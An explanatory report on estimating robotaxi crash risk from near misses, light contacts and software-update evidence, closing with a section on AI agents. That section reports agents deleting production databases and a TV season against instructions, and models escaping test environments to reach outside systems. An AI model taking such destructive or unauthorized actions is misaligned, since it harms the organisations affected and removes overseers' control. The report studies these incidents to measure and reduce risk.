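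Organizational weaknesses are also easy to find in companies that have hurt nobody. The Wire China's source said Hello had "tried to accomplish in months what took others years". That may be true and important, but many start-ups do the same.

A few famous crashes can't show what share of severe failures have precursors. They do show that one cause of a crash can have precursors while another doesn't, as with Uber's drivers and its software.

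### How finely to describe a cause

The Cruise dragging can look either foreseeable or unprecedented, depending on how an investigator describes it.

| Description | Earlier events at Cruise that match | What it would have prompted engineers to check |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict with a pedestrian | Roughly 1,100 | Caution around people in general |
| A collision with a pedestrian just after a light turns green | One known, in August 2023 | Predictions that people will clear the crosswalk in time |
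| A wrong record of where something hit the car | No published case | The recorded point of impact in every minor contact |
| A pedestrian pinned beneath the car | No known case | Whether the car should move at all after hitting someone |

The broad descriptions have many precursors but are too general to help anyone find the fault. The narrowest description is specific enough, but no earlier event fits it. Turing and Good's rule has the same difficulty because its result depends on how finely events are classified. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains could count as one kind of event, or as 16 kinds if engineers separate them by barrier, lighting and angle of approach.

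One reasonable way to choose the level is to ask whether a single repair would have fixed the cause of both events. No single repair would have fixed the causes of all 1,100 of Cruise's pedestrian conflicts. If a bad prediction caused the August contact, repairing it might have prevented the October impact and the dragging that followed. But the pullover fault would have remained for the next person who ended up under a car. Repairing whatever made a car misrecord an impact after a harmless scrape would have addressed the pullover fault.

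The 2024 contact in Wuhan only loosely matches the later Zhuzhou crash, though it is tempting to link them. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* reported Baidu's statement that the car had started moving on a green light and made minor contact with the pedestrian. This closely resembles Cruise's August contact. All it shares with the Zhuzhou crash is that a Baidu-built car hit someone on foot. If a wet road caused the Zhuzhou crash, fixing whatever went wrong in Wuhan wouldn't have helped.

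A kind of failure is also new only once. After October 2023, no robotaxi company could reasonably call a person under the car unforeseeable.

### False alarms and hindsight

Most small events are not followed by a serious crash, including nearly all of Cruise's pedestrian conflicts and Uber's interventions. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) compares the problem of rare dangerous events to detecting a rare disease, where most positive results are false even when the test is good.

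Suppose a fleet has 10,000 small events a year, and 5 of them come from faults that will cause a severe crash if nobody fixes them. A reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Engineers then replay every flagged event in simulation, which catches 90% of the dangerous events among them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
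|---|---|---|---|
| All small events | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after simulation | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The reviewer is good at the job, and yet more than 99% of the flags are false alarms. (The last row assumes that the simulation and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the same events fool both, the second check adds less.)

How a company should respond to a flag depends on how disruptive the response is and how much work it takes. With about ten flags a week, grounding the fleet for each one would be too disruptive, but running a simulation for each would be a modest amount of work. Miller asked Uber to stop testing after any crash, which by his own figures would have meant about 20 stops a month. His request for an immediate review of every minor incident would have been much easier to meet.

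After a severe crash, people look back at the four or five dangerous events that preceded it and forget the 500 false alarms that looked the same at the time. A fair test would be to give engineers a company's old incident files, without dates or outcomes, and ask them to choose the most dangerous. If they can't pick out the events that preceded a severe crash, it's unfair to blame managers for missing them.

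### Retraining

Fixing a known fault may also be harder in newer systems that use end-to-end models, which are neural networks that learn to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. In older driving software, engineers can often trace a failure to a particular rule or component. But The Wire China describes end-to-end models as able to learn to handle situations that nobody had imagined, though not yet foolproof. If they do this well, they will make the heavy tail less dangerous.

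Koopman worries that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior harder to remove. He cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and suspects that end-to-end learning is part of the reason it failed. He calls this speculation, and the school-bus case is poor evidence for it, because a remote assistant's wrong answer caused at least one of the later violations.

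In principle, retraining a car to handle one situation could cause a fault in another, because the same learned connections affect driving in both. Teaching a car to wait longer behind a school bus might change what it does behind a delivery van. The Waymo update that led cars to pass stopped school buses had a similar side effect, although Waymo doesn't attribute it to end-to-end retraining in its account.

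Retraining could also hide a fault. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 100 school buses in a year, 95 in daylight and 5 in the dark, and the company retrains the model on the daylight cases. If the model learns only how to handle buses in daylight, violations fall by 95%. The company might think it had solved the problem, but the five remaining violations happen when a child is hardest to see. The company could check by leaving some conditions, such as darkness or rain, out of the retraining data and testing the new model on them.

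## Estimating severe crash rates from near misses and light contacts

Testing a retrained model in unfamiliar conditions can expose a hidden fault, but it doesn't show how often the whole fleet will kill or seriously injure someone. Counting those crashes would show this but takes a very long time, so researchers have tried to calculate severe crash rates from milder events. They use how close each near miss came to a collision and how hard each contact was. These methods require assumptions about how severe crashes happen, though not a fixed ratio like Heinrich's.

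### How long counting takes

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and killed nobody. If deaths happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λn). By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible rate is the one that would have left only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and no known fleet was that large in 2016, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

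At its current pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos, including in San Francisco and Dallas. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles and two to about 578 million, even if the robotaxi was not at fault.

A fleet that passed this test would show only that its death rate is probably no higher than the national rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more precise conclusions.

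| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row requires about 96 events, whatever their severity. For deaths, that would take Waymo 42 years at its current pace. Even these distances are optimistic because they are based on a known, fixed human rate, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

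More data on human drivers would hardly make the comparison more certain. In Waymo's example, its own cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human data covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Waymo says it publishes a comparison only when a calculation shows it has enough miles to detect a difference, which is why it still has no separate comparison for deaths.

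One objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach is that it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that developers take many precautions before a car drives its first mile, so the miles add to confidence that already exists. Including that earlier confidence is more realistic, but the result then depends heavily on it.

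*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses two starting assumptions intended to be neutral. One treats all crash rates as equally plausible and leads to the same requirement of 275 million miles. The other, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to very low rates and, by the standard formula, would reduce the requirement to about 176 million miles.

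The cars would be equally safe under either assumption. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first assumption until engineers agree on a method for including earlier evidence. They warn that even a small software change can make that evidence unrepresentative.

### Measuring a near miss

Time to collision (TTC) is how long two road users have before they touch if neither changes speed or direction. A robotaxi that is 20 meters behind a stopped van and closing at 10 meters per second has a TTC of 2 seconds. TTC changes throughout an encounter, so researchers usually keep the lowest value. They often treat 1.5 seconds or less as critical.

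On a straight road, time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. At junctions, vehicles meet at angles, so the gap alone doesn't show which parts would touch. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) therefore draws lines from the corners of each vehicle in the direction of its motion relative to the other. TTC is then the length of the shortest line that reaches the other vehicle, divided by the vehicles' relative speed.

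Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears a crossing point 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Unlike time to collision (TTC), which is a projection, PET describes what happened. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes how Songchitruksa and Tarko used PET in 2006 to estimate right-angle crashes at urban intersections.

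Neither measure reflects how severe a crash would be. Two cars can have a time-to-collision of 1 second whether they are moving slowly through a parking lot or driving on a 45 mph road.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses below some threshold doesn't give a crash probability either. An older approach multiplied the count by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses, which has the same weakness as the accident pyramid.

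### From near misses to a crash count

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events beyond the range of the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record. For driving, researchers measure how quickly near misses become rarer as the time to collision (TTC) shrinks, then extend that pattern to a TTC of zero, which is a crash.

The calculation has five steps:

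1. Record the lowest TTC in each encounter.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters below it.
3. For each of these, calculate y, the number of seconds by which its TTC fell below the threshold. A TTC of 1.1 seconds gives y = 0.4.
4. Fit a curve to the values of y and read off the chance that y reaches 1.5, where the vehicles touch.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of near misses.

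If the threshold is extreme enough, the values of y should approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that a near miss gets no closer than y is

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how far past the threshold near misses typically go. The shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out, and if ξ is negative, y can't exceed σ/|ξ|. The chance that a near miss turns out to be a crash is

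1 − G(1.5) = (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose a fleet has 5,000 such near misses per million miles, and the best fit is σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. The chance of a crash per near miss is then (1 − 0.5)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. This gives an estimated 4.9 crashes per million miles, even if the fleet has not yet had a crash.

The result is very sensitive to ξ, as the same example shows with σ held at 0.3.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Expected crashes per million miles |
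|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 315 | 16 |
| −0.10 | 1 in 1,024 | 4.9 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,321 | 0.5 |
| −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

With only 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.09, enough to span most of the ξ values in the table. In a real fit, σ would shift along with ξ and offset part of the difference. With all 5,000 near misses, the standard error would be about 0.013. A robotaxi fleet collects near misses quickly, so sample size is less of a problem for it than for a researcher with a camera at one junction.

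### Comparisons with real crashes

Liu and colleagues tested the method at five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of traffic at each, using a model trained on recordings of human drivers, and compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. When they fitted each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the real crash rates, compared with three when they pooled the hours.

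This result supports the method less than it seems to, because each junction had only one to eight crashes over the three years. The intervals were therefore wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five. The paper's formula also leaves out step 5, multiplying by the number of near misses, and its rounded parameters suggest that the predictions left it out too. If so, the correct predictions would be higher, perhaps many times higher.

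The study's conventional simulation, in which cars follow simple rules, gave no usable predictions. Counting crashes in the learned simulation was worse, implying 47,304 a year at a junction that actually had fewer than three. The model's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. The model also produced no speeds above about 22 mph, and the study didn't separate crashes by severity, so it provides little evidence about serious ones.

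Betschinske and colleagues review earlier work in which Åsljung and others applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving. The resulting collision estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than direct counting, but their accuracy depended heavily on the choice of near-miss measure. An analyst can find a measure that reproduces a known collision rate, but a company with a new kind of vehicle has no known rate to check against.

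*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Estimating a road's crash risk is a different task from predicting a robotaxi fleet's later crashes.

Waymo's record could be used to test crash forecasts meaningfully, but only for milder crashes. With 183 injury crashes, a forecast would have to come within about 15% of the true count to fall inside the 95% interval. There were only three serious crashes, so two forecasts could differ fourteenfold and both fall inside the 95% interval for that count. A company could also look for evidence of a trend by checking whether its monthly estimates rose and fell with its injury crashes.

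### Weighting contacts by speed

An injury-risk curve converts the speed of an impact into a probability of serious injury. Researchers fit it to past crashes for which they know both the speed and the outcome. For people inside vehicles they usually use delta-V, and for pedestrians the speed of the vehicle that hits them. The curve is often S-shaped:

p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bv))

Adding up the probabilities for all of a fleet's contacts gives an expected number of serious injuries, even if none occurred. For example, on an invented curve with a = 5 and b = 0.15 per mph, a fleet that has hit pedestrians 100 times at 5 mph and 5 times at 30 mph would have 1.4 expected serious injuries from the slow contacts and 1.9 from the fast ones. A simple count would give the slow contacts 20 times as much weight as the fast ones.

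Because robotaxi contacts are mostly light, the total can depend on the low end of the curve, where there are the fewest serious injuries to fit. If the true risk at 5 mph were 0.2% instead of 1.4%, the slow contacts would add up to only 0.2 expected serious injuries.

### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, for example, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the 9-year-old girl had got out of a car in a line of traffic and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV.

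Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The estimate comes from Waymo's own model, which KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* traces to work the company published in 2022. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, confirms the 17 mph and the braking, but it gives no impact speed, comparison with a human driver, or probable cause.

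The invented curve gives these risks:

| Case | Impact speed | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's account of its car | 6 mph | 1.6% |
| Waymo's model of an attentive human | 14 mph | 5.2% |
| No braking | 17 mph | 7.9% |

If Waymo's figures are right, its car cut the risk by about two-thirds compared with the modeled human. The advantage comes from braking roughly 0.3 seconds earlier, assuming both brake equally hard.

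But the comparison assumes that the human would also have approached at 17 mph. The Autopian quotes NHTSA's description of the scene, which included other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared. The modeled human brakes from 17 mph to 14 mph, which reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. From 12 mph, the same braking would reduce the impact speed to √(144 − 93), or about 7 mph, and a slower car would also have had more room to brake. An attentive human going 12 mph would therefore have done about as well as the Waymo or better.

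Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out to KQED that many real drivers would have been going faster. The speed limit was 25 mph. So the Waymo may have done better than a typical driver there, but no better than a cautious one.

The 1.6% also depends on when the girl happened to step out. If she had stepped out a little earlier, the car would have stopped short of her, and if she had stepped out later, it might have hit her at the full 17 mph. Engineers can replay the encounter with different timings and average the risks. If no contact, 6 mph and 17 mph were equally likely, the average risk would be 3.2%, twice that of the actual contact. The same method would also assign some risk to encounters in which the car stopped in time, which crash reports leave out.

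Impact speed is a poor guide to some injuries. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, causing moderate injuries, according to KQED. The Cruise that dragged a pedestrian did so at no more than 7.7 mph. A curve fitted to ordinary impacts would predict almost no harm from either event.

### When severe crashes arise differently

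Extreme value theory assumes that the process behind near misses is smooth enough to extend to cases nobody has observed, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* explains. In driving, this means a crash has to be a near miss that went slightly further. The assumption fits a car that usually brakes in time and occasionally brakes a little late, but not one that fails to detect something and doesn't brake at all.

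Suppose the fleet with 4.9 crashes per million miles has one serious injury per 1,000 of those crashes, or about one every 200 million miles. Suppose it also has a separate software fault that makes it fail to detect an obstacle and hit it at full speed once every 50 million miles. If half of those crashes cause a serious injury, the fault adds one serious injury every 100 million miles, so the fleet's true rate is about three times the forecast.

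The near misses would not reveal this. In 10 million miles, the fleet would record 50,000 of them, and the fault would have an 82% chance of never appearing. The fitted curve could match the data perfectly and still leave out two-thirds of the serious injuries.

With driver assistance, severe crashes probably depart more often from the pattern seen in near misses. Most near misses involve a driver who is watching and brakes in time. In the frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analyzed, most drivers braked in the last second or not at all. Extrapolating from the near misses of attentive drivers would therefore underestimate how often inattentive drivers crash.

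If a company calculates time to collision from the objects its software detected, its data will omit a near miss with a pedestrian the software didn't detect, however close the car came. Running a separate, slower detection program over the recordings would recover some of these near misses. It would help most with faults that often cause harmless close passes, and least with the rare new failures that make up a heavy tail.

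## How software updates break the safety record

A crash forecast describes the software that drove the miles it is based on. Standard statistical methods assume that the crash rate is the same in the miles already driven and the miles to come. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) point out in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, strictly, any change to the software therefore invalidates the old evidence. A company that took this literally would have to start counting miles from zero after every release, even if most of the driving stayed the same.

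An update can remove a fault, add one, or change how the cars behave in a situation that nobody tested. Human drivers change gradually and one at a time, whereas a whole robotaxi fleet can change within days. Waymo began installing its fix for freeway construction zones on June 16, 2026, and every driverless car had it by June 29. At Waymo's current mileage, a new fault that caused one collision every million miles would cause about four collisions a week.

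One release can also contain several changes. According to NHTSA's recall file, the freeway release improved how the cars recognize construction zones, made them slow down when they might be in one, and changed how they respond to emergency vehicles there. If rear-end collisions had risen afterwards, the crash counts alone couldn't have shown which change was responsible.

### How often the driver changes

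Federal crash reports have fields for the system, hardware and software versions. Companies can claim these are confidential, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) explains that the agency then redacts them without first ruling on the claim. Tesla withholds its software version, but Waymo's reports name a system version.

A September 2025 crash report, republished as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), lists a Waymo Jaguar with "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists the same version for a Jaguar that crashed in Austin in February 2026. For May 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists Version 11 for a Jaguar in Austin and still Version 10 for one in Santa Monica.

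The software changes more often than these version numbers show. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across the fleet in November 2025, between the first two of these reports, but the label stayed at Version 10.

The hardware is changing too. Waymo's sixth-generation system runs on a different vehicle, the Zeekr RT, which Waymo has renamed the Ojai. According to Platform Aeronaut, one driverless Zeekr had Version 10 in a March 2026 report, and another had Version 11 in a July report. Waymo's driverless cars therefore used at least four combinations of hardware and software in the first half of 2026. Outsiders can count the crashes for each combination but can't calculate crash rates, because Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by version.

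A safety record can become less relevant when cars start driving on new kinds of roads, even if the software stays the same. Waymo's safety record comes mostly from surface streets, and those miles gave little warning of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes.

### Why Waymo pools its versions

Waymo's safety page combines results from all its software versions because, the company says, dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions. It also says pooling is common in vehicle-safety research, where studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems to estimate the technology's overall effect. Waymo adds that its mileage has grown so fast that most of it is recent. By its published figures, 53% of the miles came after September 2025.

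These are good reasons to pool the data when judging whether Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but they don't help much when judging whether the latest release is safe. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, about two and a half weeks' driving for the whole fleet. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, but Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

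Waymo agrees that these are separate questions and says it answers the second through its release approval process. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company reviews each release against twelve criteria. Reviewers compare the release's predicted collision rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases, using real and simulated collisions. They also test how the software responds to other road users' mistakes. Finally, they track how often engineers discover new kinds of situation that could cause severe injuries, which is a useful check for a heavy tail of rare, severe events.

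The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage or a slower rollout in some cities.

In these reviews, Waymo uses data from earlier versions only if they "remain behaviorally relevant". It therefore discounts some old miles, but it hasn't published its method for doing so or the pass marks for the twelve criteria. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a system is ready. The August 2025 release that led cars to pass stopped school buses presumably went through this process, so approval doesn't guarantee that a release adds no faults.

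### How much should old miles count?

Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles on old versions and 10 million on a new one, without a serious crash on either. Under the 3/n rule, the highest plausible rate of serious crashes for the new version depends on how much weight the old miles get.

| Weight of old miles | Miles that count | Upper bound per million miles | Compared with Waymo's human benchmark (0.21) |
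|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 210 million | 0.014 | 93% lower |
| Half | 110 million | 0.027 | 87% lower |
| None | 10 million | 0.30 | 43% higher |

Giving the old miles half weight only doubles the bound, but ignoring them raises it 21-fold. A weight of just over 2% would bring the bound down to the human benchmark, so the important question is whether the old miles count at all.

Applying a single weight to all miles driven before an update is crude, though. Those miles are nearly as informative as new ones if the release did no harm, but if it added a fault, they provide no evidence of how often that fault will cause a crash. The right weight depends on how confident engineers can be that the release did no harm.

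### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do this calculation. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible crash rate and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. Few engineers could justify such detailed starting beliefs, and the answer depends heavily on them when crashes are rare. The conservative version requires only a few statements that engineers can defend. It then finds the lowest confidence that any set of starting beliefs consistent with those statements would give.

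Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to deaths. In their main example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of human drivers'. They want to be 95% confident that it is no higher than human drivers'. The least favorable assumption is that, if the cars miss their target, their death rate is only just above the human rate, because a much higher rate would show up sooner. After n miles without a death, their confidence is approximately

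c = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−hn))

where h is the human death rate per mile. Confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the 3/n rule. With only 10% confidence at the start, the engineers would need 476 million.

Suppose the company updates the software after those 69 million miles. The number of miles the new version must drive without a death depends on how confident the engineers are that it is at least as safe as the old one.

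| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A single percentage point of doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it is probably at least as safe. This is because the engineers started with 90% confidence that the old version met a demanding target, but for the new version they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

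In this model, a long enough clean record for the old version reduces confidence in the new one. The record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and the least favorable assumption is that the update made things worse in exactly that case.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this problem with a stronger assumption, which is that engineers would be equally confident in the update however safe the old version turned out to be. This might be reasonable if the update only adds an independent safety monitor. Old miles then always help, but only up to a limit. If q is the engineers' confidence that the update did no harm, r is the crash rate they want to rule out, and n is the new version's miles without a crash, the limit is approximately

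c = q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−rn))

Before the new version has driven any miles, the limit is q. If there is a 10% chance that the update did harm, even a billion clean miles on the old version can't justify more than 90% confidence in the new one. Ten million clean miles on the new version would raise the limit to 99% for the claim that it has fewer serious crashes than Waymo's human benchmark, but only to 92% for the claim that it has at least ten times fewer.

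Choosing q is hard. Engineers could base it on how often similar updates have done harm. Waymo's August 2025 release and a Cruise update in January 2023 both added faults, but outsiders don't know how many other releases added none. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety, so engineers can't assume that every update is probably harmless.

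Machine learning makes it harder to decide whether data from earlier software versions still counts. Safety standards accept evidence that a system is "proven in use", but *CUBICS* (2026) notes that they don't explain how to apply this to machine-learning components that change over time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that data from earlier versions of such components probably can't support claims about reliability, because nobody can explain the models well enough. That may rule out using the old crash counts, but engineers can still replay the old recordings with the new software.

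*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to changes of setting. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. That ratio depends on the numbers assumed in the example, so Waymo couldn't apply it to its own miles. It would be particularly hard to justify for a move from city streets to freeways, where the speeds and hazards are different. The study also keeps the software fixed and leaves updates to future work.

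### The first days after a release

A company can limit the harm from a bad release by installing it on a few cars first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose expanding the use of a new system in stages, using safe driving in each stage to justify the next.

Suppose a company is 90% confident that a release adds no serious fault, but has no idea how often such a fault would cause a crash. If the release drives a million miles without a crash caused by a fault, the chance that it will drive another million without one is at least 97%, however often the fault would cause crashes. After 10 million clean miles, the chance for the next million is more than 99%. The first miles are still risky, but if only a few cars run the new version, the company has time to stop the rollout before a common fault causes many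 crashes.

Waymo releases software in phases and monitors the early cars more closely. Phased releases let it compare old and new versions on the same streets in the same weather. The comparison is less useful if Waymo updates one city at a time, because differences between the cities could then explain any difference in results.

The table shows how long it would take to detect a doubling in the rate of each event if a tenth of Waymo's fleet ran the new version and drove 400,000 miles a week. It uses the same statistical standard as the earlier estimates for Waymo's whole fleet. The first three rates are invented, and the last two are Waymo's.

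| Event | Miles per event | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 200 | Under an hour |
| Hard braking | 1,000 | 4 hours |
| Light contact | 100,000 | 16 days |
| Injury crash | 1.5 million | 7 to 8 months |
| Serious crash | 90 million | 39 years |

Near misses and hard braking could reveal a change in driving on the first day after an update. Waymo already compares frequent measurements between releases in what it calls a "hillclimbing report", which informs the approval decision but isn't one of the twelve criteria. A company that tracks many such measurements will get false alarms. If it tracks 100, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look worse after a harmless update.

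A real change can still be hard to interpret. Hard braking might double after an update because the cars brake for shadows, or because they now notice pedestrians they used to miss. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

Recording what kind of mistake the software made would help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that without this detail, even assessors who try to be cautious can dangerously overestimate the software's reliability. For example, suppose an emergency-braking system makes 90 false alarms and misses 10 real hazards over some distance. After an update, it makes 60 false alarms and misses 30 hazards over the same distance. Its total errors have fallen by 10%, but the dangerous ones have tripled.

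If nothing changes in the first few days, the company can rule out a broad decline in how the cars drive, but not a rare fault. A fault that appears once every 5 million miles would have an 85% chance of not appearing in the first two weeks of this rollout. The events most closely tied to severe crashes, such as running a red light or passing a stopped school bus, are much rarer than hard braking, so a change in their rate takes longer to detect. Replaying recorded encounters before the release could shorten the wait, but only for situations that engineers have thought to test.

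## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

AI agents are general-purpose models that carry out tasks by writing code, using accounts and operating other software. Their developers also hope small failures will predict serious ones.

Driving should be one of the easier fields in which to learn from small events. Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure, and companies must report most robotaxi crashes. Collisions are physical and hard to miss, a car's speed and mass limit the harm it can do, and human drivers provide a benchmark. These conditions all hold less well for AI agents. Yet even in driving, Waymo's 271.3 million miles were too few to show whether its minor and serious crash rates rise and fall together.

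### Serious incidents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this among 487 publicly disclosed events. In April 2026, another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). An agent with access to a production server later erased a finished television season, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

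Other incidents happened during safety tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this disclosure led the company, which develops the Claude models, to review its own tests. Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

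### Incidents per what?

Anthropic reports how many transcripts it searched, so readers can calculate rates. A separate incident occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Search or test | Runs with an incident | Total | Rate |
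|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, of security tests that might have had internet access | 6 | About 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many other tests and training tasks | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

The last row counts a somewhat broader kind of event, any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organizations. But most of the difference between the first two rows comes from which transcripts are included in the total. Anthropic had found the fourth incident, a single run, in a separate set of transcripts before it began its wider search. The wider search found no others as severe, but it added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the total, many of which probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone.

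AI agents have no obvious unit of exposure equivalent to a mile driven. One transcript might record a task that took seconds, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Counting hours or commands would help, but an hour spent summarizing documents carries less risk than an hour with the password to a payroll system.

Public databases usually have no total from which to calculate a rate. Kumar and colleagues say their registry can't be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors, and their figures show how misleading such comparisons could be. Among the generative systems that took an action themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% for assistants. But most of the assistant records came from researchers who had found a weakness before it hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry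 for how each event became public, the figures were 45% and 42%.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on press attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect OpenAI's safety, its popularity or how often journalists write about it.

Even robotaxi data become less useful in a general AI database. The OECD's machine-written entry *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* combines a fatal collision, blocked emergency services and injuries to test drivers from sudden braking, and it gives no mileage.

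### What developers have to report

A robotaxi company has to report even scraping a pole, but California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". According to National Law Review, these include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI agent deleting a company's database appears to fall outside the law, so reports under SB 53 will cover only the most serious incidents.

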